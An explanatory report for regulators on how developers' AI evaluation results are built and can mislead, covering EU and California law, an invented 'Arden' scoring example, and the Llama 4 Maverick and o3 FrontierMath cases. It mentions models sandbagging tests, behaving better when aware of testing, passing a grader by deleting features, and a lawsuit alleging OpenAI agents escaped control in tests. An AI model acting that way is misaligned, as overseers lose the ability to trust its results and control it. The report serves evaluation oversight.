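# What regulators need to understand to scrutinize developers' model evaluations

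## What developers submit and what an evaluation result is made of

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Testers give the model a set of tasks under fixed conditions, score its output, and draw a conclusion about what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, evaluate new models before release and describe the tests and results in a model report, which they usually publish as a "system card" or "model card". Some tests measure useful skills, such as programming, and others measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most people don't read the whole report and see only its headline claim, the single score or sentence that announcements and news stories repeat.

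Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to report on their tests. The officials who receive these reports did not run the tests and often have only the developer's account of them, but they must still decide whether the results support the developer's conclusion.

### What officials receive and may demand

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them to identify and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that come with the most capable models. This is one of four duties in the Act's Article 55(1), according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office can request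 information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office's powers escalate in steps. The office first demands documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order measures. The law caps fines at the higher of two figures, so the ceiling for small providers is 15 million euros. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin points out that a provider can be fined merely for giving misleading answers.

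The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and a provider go over the provider's risk work, as "a first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not settle, but it has begun to use them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In September a Commission spokesperson reminded journalists that it could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this remark new in connection with actual incidents. In November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes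 those questions and an open letter in which civil-society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check evaluation results.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, covers how providers should test their models. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

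The appendix on model evaluations in the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is stricter than most people would guess from reading system cards. It requires three kinds of rigor. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting and free of flaws in method. External validity means the result can serve as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. Reproducibility means another team with the same data, code and conditions would get a consistent result.

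The appendix also requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or extra training. At a minimum, elicitation must match what a realistic misuser could achieve and the tools and software the model will have in expected use. Testers need a relevant doctorate, a record of designing recognized evaluations, or about three years' experience in the field. They also need time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an adequate minimum for most risks and methods. Their access should include, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. That version is often a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained without refusals in order to measure what the model can do. Their budget must cover long runs,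 repeat runs, and engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable.

The developer reports all this in a document that it must give the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. Only national security law justifies redactions. The document must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with an account of how the developer elicited and scored them. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of input and output from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The public may get only a summary, so an AI Office official who works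 only from the published system card will miss most of the information the Code provides.

California's law is less detailed than the Code on testing and more direct about honesty. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement, which they can do in a system card. The law has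 no equivalent of the Code's rules on elicitation, staff or time, and it lets developers redact trade secrets.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The exception probably protects many claims based on sincere but poor testing. But what counts as reasonable depends on what competent testers do, so an official who knows how a score can go wrong can better argue that a claim was unreasonable. Officials can also use general consumer law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition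 Law, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but had made only 27 such cases public, as Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

New York has enacted its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three have faced the threat of federal preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that two members of the House of Representatives put forward in June 2026, which would override state AI laws for three years.

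The US federal government screens frontier models on terms that few people outside it know. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework that governs which models developers can release. The first batch of records came to 132 pages, with nearly all the substance blacked out. A state official or foreign regulator can therefore learn very little from federal approval, because they cannot see what the model had to pass.

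The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a public body that evaluates models but does not regulate them. AISI argues that a state body can test models with national security expertise that private testers lack. In 2024 the UK government promised to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, and to build on the voluntary commitments that developers had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Apart from that promise, Britain's approach has relied on cooperation.

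### Seven components of one score

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, Arden, "repairs 80% of software flaws". The developer, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. The claim is based on a test in which Arden solved 400 of 500 tasks. Changing any of seven things can change the result: the checkpoint, the set of tasks, the prompt, the scaffold, the number of attempts and computing budget allowed, the grader, and the statistic.

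During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints. Arden's developer tested the checkpoint of 3 March, trained it further to give shorter answers, and released the resulting version on 24 March. The 80% was measured on the earlier version. It may well hold for the later one, but nobody has shown that. The Code of Practice addresses this problem by requiring signatories to describe the versions they release and to compare scores across versions. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

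The 500 tasks form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Arden's tasks come from public software projects, where the flaws and their repairs have been online for years. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Suppose that 100 of the repairs were in Arden's training data and that it reproduced all 100. It would then have solved 300 of the other 400 tasks, or 75%. One protection is a hold-out set, a set of questions that someone keeps from the developer so that results on them can be trusted.

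A prompt is the text that gives the model its task. When the prompt contains only the instruction, Arden refuses 60 of the tasks because they read like requests to hack something, and each refusal counts as a failure. If it would otherwise have solved four in five of those tasks, the refusals lower its score to about 70%. The developer's prompt included a sentence saying that the software's owner had authorized the work, which eliminated the refusals. Including that sentence is legitimate, but a reader needs to know about it.

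Arden also used a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold let Arden open files, run the faulty program, read the error messages and revise its repair. A customer who pastes code into a chat window has no such scaffold, and the same checkpoint might then repair 55% of the programs.

The number of attempts can matter even more. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved when each gets one attempt. Pass@k is the share solved when each task gets k attempts and counts as solved if any of them succeeds. A model that solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose Arden always solves 300 of the 500 tasks and solves each of the remaining 200 half the time. With one attempt per task, it solves 300 + 100 = 400 on average, which is the announced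 80%. With five, the same model's chance on each uncertain task rises from 50% to about 97%, and its score rises to about 99%. Allowing more time or money can also raise the score, since a model that may write more reasoning, or work for three hours instead of ten minutes, often solves more tasks. Developers do vary these settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the Code's elicitation rule with the practice of eight developers, records pass@5 results in weapons-related tests and flexible limits on text length in cyber tests.

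A grader then decides whether each answer counts as correct. The grader can be a test program, a person or another model. Arden's is a program that checks whether the software still crashes. On 20 tasks, Arden stopped the crash by deleting the feature that contained the flaw, and the grader passed all 20. Passing a task by a method that its rules forbid or its designers did not intend is called cheating. Without those 20 passes, Arden's score is 76%. Someone who read the transcripts might notice the cheating, but five random samples from the 500, the minimum under the Code, would include at least one of the 20 cheats less than one time in five. An official would have to ask for about 70 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

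The last component is the statistic, the rule that turns 500 results into one figure. If the test software broke down on 25 of the tasks that Arden failed, and the developer leaves those tasks out, the score rises from 80% (400 of 500) to 84% (400 of 475). The developer could also run the whole test three times and report the best run. Because of the 200 uncertain tasks, Arden's score varies from run to run by about 1.4 points, and the best of three runs averages more than a point above the true mean.

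### Sampling error and what it omits

Even with all seven components settled, the 500 tasks are only a sample of the flaws that testers could have tested Arden on, and a different 500 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies because of this sampling. For a score of p on n tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which for Arden is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.5 points, so Arden's runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the full population of similar tasks.

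The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the margin around a score of 80% grows to about 11 points. The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If one model scores 80% on 500 tasks and a rival scores 83% on a separate sample of 500, the margin on the three-point difference is nearly 5 points, so the rival's lead could be luck. The margin is usually smaller when both models are tested on the same tasks, but calculating it requires each model's result on every task.

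The formula is also unreliable when the success rate is at or near 0% or 100%, which matters for tests of dangerous abilities. If a model fails all 20 tasks in such a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A more suitable method is to calculate the highest true success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of 20 straight failures. That rate is about 14%, which is high if an attacker can try repeatedly.

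A further assumption is that the tasks are independent. If Arden's 500 tasks come in 50 groups of ten, and the tasks in each group are so similar that the model solves all ten or none, the test provides about as much information as 50 independent tasks, and the correct margin of error is 11 points again. The Code lists adequate sample sizes and measures of statistical significance as examples of how to show internal validity. SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer can comply without reporting a margin of error.

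Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were drawn. Four of Arden's scores fall outside its range of 76.5% to 83.5%: 75% on tasks absent from its training data, 76% when cheats are not counted, 55% without a scaffold and 99% with five attempts. A larger test would narrow the interval but fix none of these problems. The interval also doesn't account for test-deployment mismatch, a difference between test conditions and conditions of use that makes the result a poor guide to use. Each of Arden's tasks contains one flaw that somebody has already found, which is not guaranteed of a company's own software. A model that repairs known flaws well may be mediocre at noticing unknown ones.

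### Two directions of error

Arden's 80% score is evidence that the model is a capable programmer, which matters to customers, and that it could be dangerous, which matters to regulators. A model that can find and repair flaws has much of the skill it needs to exploit them. The developer therefore benefits from a high score when selling the model and from a low one when a regulator is assessing it. These incentives can bias results even if the developer never lies, because testing involves dozens of small decisions and people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

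A reader checking the claim of usefulness should look for anything that could have raised the score: contamination, cheating, a lenient grader, extra attempts, or reporting the best of several runs. For the claim of safety, the concern is that the score could be too low. Suppose the developer's framework sets its capability threshold at 85% on this test. Arden's entire confidence interval lies below that, and the developer concludes in its model report that no stronger safeguards are necessary. Yet an attacker with five attempts and a way to check which one worked would get 99%. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability shown in a test and the ability that better elicitation would show, and here it reverses the conclusion. The Code directs signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and lists under-elicitation as one reason for it.

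A model can also lower its own score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The Code requires developers to minimize this risk. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes sandbagging easier. It also makes tests of behavior less reliable, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use.

Whether a high or low score favors the developer depends on the claim it is making, and the subject of the test is an unreliable guide. A high refusal rate on dangerous requests supports a claim of safety, as does a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. The refusal rate may be inflated if the requests were too easy to recognize, so that is what needs checking. Errors that run against the developer's interest can strengthen its case. If a model failed nearly every task in the weapons test despite hints, unlimited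 attempts and a scaffold built by experts, that help makes the low score more convincing. Failure is also stronger evidence of inability if the test was contaminated and the model had already seen some of the answers.

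## Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena: the tested model was not the released model

In April 2025 Meta announced a new model, Llama 4 Maverick, and cited a score from a different version of the model. Anyone could download the released version, so outsiders could test it, and within a week they had a result to compare with Meta's.

### How votes become a rating

LMArena is a public website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and has since shortened its name to Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but those votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

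LMArena rates models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, which a plain win rate would not. The method gives each model a rating R and assumes that model A beats model B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). The site uses the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model should win half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, about 51% of the time with a 10-point lead, and about 64% with a 100-point lead. If a new model wins 64% of its contests against opponents rated 1300, its rating will be about 1400. The method can also compare two models that have never faced each other, through the opponents they share. People often call these ratings Elo scores, after a similar system in chess.

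The rating measures which answers visitors like. Nobody checks whether the answers are correct, and a visitor who doesn't know the subject may well prefer a confident, well-formatted wrong answer to a terse correct one.

### Meta's claim and the fine print

Meta's launch post of 5 April, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credits Maverick with the best performance-to-cost ratio in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That rating put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a striking result for a model that anyone could download.

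*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reports that researchers then found fine print in Meta's documentation describing the version on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality". The version people could download was different. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the model's second-place ranking, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

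Two days after the launch, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was customized to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, with the requests, answers and votes, and promised to test the downloadable version.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. LMArena's style control setting estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect from the ratings. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. It also lost ground in an Arena analysis that adjusts for emotional tone and emoji as well as style.

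By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. The rank makes the difference look somewhat larger than it was, because many models had nearly the same rating. The released model also did reasonably well on other benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and its page *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release. Still, on LMArena it ranked 30 places below the experimental version, which had been second, and style control had lowered the experimental version by only three places. Either style control misses much of what makes an answer likeable, or the two versions differed in more than style.

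Meta did not dispute that the versions were different. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Entering a custom version broke no explicit rule of the site. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called a separate rumor that Meta had trained its models on test questions "simply not true". He thought users were seeing uneven quality because the services hosting the model had not yet set it up properly. That may explain some of the early complaints, but not the second-place ranking, which belonged to a version those services did not have.

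In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after years as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's summary of the interview, *'Results Were Fudged'*, quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes further than anything Meta had conceded, since it concerns several benchmarks and an intention to raise the scores. LeCun was sharply critical of Meta throughout the interview, as The Decoder notes, so his remark should be treated with some caution, but it fits what was already public. It is also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can pick a different variant for each test without training any of them on the test questions.

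### The best of 27 variants

Meta had tested many versions on LMArena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 anonymous variants from Meta, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10. LMArena itself has counted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models. Developers saw the private results and could choose which variant to publish, and the scores of the others never appeared.

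Reporting only the best of many results raises the score even without any tuning. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter considers LMArena one of the best leaderboards, but he points out that when a company enters many variants, some will do well purely by chance (Reiter, 2025).

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that all 27 variants have a true rating of 1400, and that luck in the voting gives each measured rating a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. This is realistic, since the Bradley-Terry formula implies an error of about 11 points for 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Any one variant has only about a 2% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is a little under half. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer that publishes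 its best result will on average report about 1420 for a model whose true rating is 1400.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, so a developer that tests ten gains three quarters of what Meta could have gained from testing 27.

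Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere, on LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Meta's variants were surely not all equally good. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points, and the best of 27 will measure about 36 points above the average variant. On average, 225/325 of that lead, or 25 points, is real, and the other 11 are luck. Real differences between variants therefore raise the best score and reduce the part of it due to luck. The variants were also not 27 independent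 draws, because versions of one model tend to resemble each other more than separate models would, which narrows the real differences, and because a developer can use the votes on early variants to shape later ones.

Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final scores, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 1417 was luck. Luck probably accounted for a small part. A lucky 10 or 20 points moves a model a few places, as it did with the identical copies, but a fall from second to 32nd most likely means the released model was really different. The 25 real points in the example benefit customers only if the developer releases the winning variant.

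### LMArena's reply and its new rules

Arena disputed much of the paper. Its best objection concerns a simulation in which private testing appeared to add 100 points to a score. Arena wrote that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. The paper's figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena's own simulation put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A simple calculation gives a similar result, since 3,000 votes reduce the random error to about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high.

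*Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind the reply, adds that the paper's simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Arena also argued that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

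Arena seems to be right about the size of the effect. The overlapping margins of error are a weaker defense, because a developer with many entries can exploit differences within those margins. Fresh votes can correct a lucky score only for the version that receives them, so they would never have revealed that people were downloading a different version. Arena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 entry. Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, so it has a commercial stake in the argument, as Cohere does.

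LMArena has since changed its rules. In its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it stated that every developer may test multiple variants and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena last updated in April 2026, contains the change most relevant to this case. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. When a developer releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

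Developers can still test many variants, and the policy does not require them to publish how many. It also lets them choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The same model may therefore behave differently for a customer who gives it other instructions.

### What Meta disclosed and what it left out

Meta disclosed that the version was unusual. The launch post called it an "experimental chat version", the fine print mentioned conversationality, and the name on LMArena ended in "Experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* observes that Meta did not point out that the result did not apply to the freely available model. The launch post also doesn't explain how the two versions differed or mention any other variants.

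An official who relied on the model card would not have seen the LMArena claim. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's published material, reproduces the card's benchmark tables, which contain no LMArena result. The survey advises anyone who reports a result to name the exact released file and, ideally, its revision. Even "the released Maverick" is ambiguous, because Meta distributes the chat model in two forms, one of them compressed to run on less hardware. Meta ran the card's benchmarks on uncompressed models.

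If an official had asked Meta whether the tested model was the exact version it was releasing, an honest answer would have exposed the problem, because the two versions were different. For a downloadable model, an official can check the answer by having someone repeat the test on the public files, as LMArena did. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the official needs version records or access to the model. The question is worth asking about any score that a developer announces before a release. OpenAI's o3, for example, also changed between its preview and its release.

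An official should also ask how many other versions the developer tested. If Meta had answered "27", the official would have had good reason to request the other 26 results, though the number alone would not have proved the score wrong. The same question applies to safety tests, because a developer that tests 27 versions for dangerous skills and reports only the least capable will understate the danger. In both cases, the simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again, because a lucky score is unlikely to recur.

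## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath: how test settings change a score

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model and announced that it had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics on which no earlier model had scored above 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%. As with Llama 4 Maverick, the released model was not the one behind the developer's claim. This time the test settings also differed, and they probably account for much of the gap.

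More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. In Epoch AI's version of the test, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The grader compares that answer with the correct one and gives one point or none, so a model that uses a sound method but makes a mistake at the end earns nothing.

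### Who owned the questions

Epoch AI used new problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that no model could have been trained on the answers. Many of the contributing mathematicians assumed that no AI company would see the problems either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had access to them and had paid for the benchmark, under an agreement that barred Epoch AI from naming the company until the o3 announcement. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's involvement that day in a footnote thanking the company "for their support in creating the benchmark".

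The footnote did not mention access to the questions. After complaints in January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50, a hold-out set for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI was still finalizing those 50, so in December nobody could have used them to check OpenAI's result. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on held-out problems.

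OpenAI had verbally promised Epoch AI not to train its models on the material. Access can help a developer even if it keeps such a promise. Unlike a rival without the questions, the developer can run the test on as many experimental versions as it likes and keep developing the ones that score well, much as Meta could choose among its variants on LMArena.

One way to look for an unfair advantage is to compare a model's scores on the problems whose solutions the developer has with its scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model. In the main part of the benchmark, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 held-out ones. Epoch AI did not find this difference statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the difference is nearly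 15 points, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage.

In Tier 4, a separate set of the hardest problems, the difference was reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that it didn't. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of them were held out from OpenAI. Neither model seems to have gained much from OpenAI's access.

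These models came after o3, so they don't directly settle anything about it. But OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems on which the released o3 scored about 10%. If OpenAI had trained that version on those solutions, the score should have been far higher.

A hold-out set protects against leaked answers but not against mistakes in the answer key. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. All the 2024 and 2025 scores, from both OpenAI and Epoch AI, come from the uncorrected version.

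### Why 25% became 10%

Epoch AI published its o3 result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). OpenAI's explanation was that the released o3 was "tuned for speed" (quoted in Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing during the test, or a different set of problems.

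The choice of problems can explain part of the drop, but not all of it. Epoch AI ran o3 on 290 problems and believed that OpenAI might have used an early set of 180. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed every one of the other 110, it would still have solved 45 of 290, or about 16%, which is higher than its score in Epoch AI's run.

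OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for chat and other products, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's benchmark of visual puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more. The released version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The effect on FrontierMath was not necessarily as large. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not directly trained the released model on it, which could explain some of the fall. The preview also had more computing than OpenAI made available to users.

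A smaller model, o3-mini, gives better evidence of how settings affect scores. When OpenAI (2025) released it in January, the company reported that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt "when prompted to use a Python tool", but called the numbers provisional. Epoch AI tested the same model at the same effort level and got 11%. Access to Python can't explain this threefold gap, because Epoch AI's scaffold also provided it. A difference in model can't explain it either, unless OpenAI tested an unreleased version of o3-mini.

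More computing is the best-supported explanation. Glazer discussed the o3-mini results in the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by an employee of the EU's AI Office writing in a personal capacity. Glazer reported that OpenAI had given the model drastically longer to reason than users could, and that the model often used the time well, catching and correcting its own mistakes. Epoch AI's limits were tighter. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit for each problem tenfold, to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because more and more models were reaching the old one.

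OpenAI's scaffold may have helped too, though no published test isolates its effect on FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks with an open-source scaffold and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. A scaffold probably matters less in mathematics, where the model has fewer files and programs to handle.

So most of the gap probably comes from differences in computing power, scaffold and model version, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. But they could have predicted the lower score. A month before o3's release, Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's announcements had given two figures each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's results, about 10% for o3 and 11% for o3-mini, were close to the lower figures. Glazer did not know exactly what the higher figures meant, but he was fairly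 sure that the public could not get that performance from the models.

In early 2025, even the people who knew FrontierMath best could not say what a score of 25% meant for mathematical ability. The AI Office employee had been "really freaked out" by the score. Glazer had been shocked too, and expected a model that achieved it to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The employee then tried o3-mini, which had a similar headline score, and found it worse at contest problems than the employee had been in ninth grade. The essay attributes most of this mismatch to the form of the problems, since FrontierMath requires answers that a program can check, while the Olympiad requires proofs. Models have improved greatly since then, and OpenAI now reports 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra.

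An official with no mathematical training could have asked OpenAI why its two scores for o3 differed, and whether customers would get the settings that produced the higher one.

### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

OpenAI's charts often combine two scores in one bar. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) points out a commonly missed caption from the launch of o1, the model before o3. The solid part of each bar showed accuracy on a single attempt, and the shaded part showed the result of a majority vote among 64 attempts.

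Pass@k, by contrast, counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing all five attempts is 0.9^5, or 59%, so its pass@5 is 41%. The score rises from 10% to 41% even though the model is no better at mathematics. The grader has the correct answer and can pick out a successful attempt, but a user can do this only if there is a way to check the answers.

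A majority vote takes the model's most common answer across many attempts at the same problem, so it needs no answer key. Developers write this as cons@64 for 64 attempts, where "cons" is short for "consensus". Voting helps when the model's most likely answer is correct and hurts when it is wrong. The table compares the two methods for a model that gives either the right answer or a single wrong one.

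| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Right answer wins a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Voting works much better if the wrong answers are scattered. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 64 attempts, the right answer comes up about six times on average, and it wins the vote as long as no wrong answer comes up as often.

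Putting a model's overall score into the pass@k formula exaggerates the benefit of extra attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in Tier 4 in each of two runs. If every problem had the same 12.5% chance of being solved each time, the model should have solved about 11 different problems across the two runs. It solved eight, because it solved four of them both times. Some problems are within a model's ability and others are beyond it, so a second attempt often repeats the first result. The formula works for one problem at a time, so an official who wants to know a model's pass@5 should ask for a measurement.

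The developer xAI used voting in a chart that compared its new model with a rival. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced in February 2025 that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. The post states that this was a cons@64 result. Data Phoenix (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee objected to the comparison with o3-mini, which scored 86.6%. With one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%, so both fell behind o3-mini. Each AIME paper has 15 questions, so Grok 3's apparent lead of 6.7 points was equivalent to one question.

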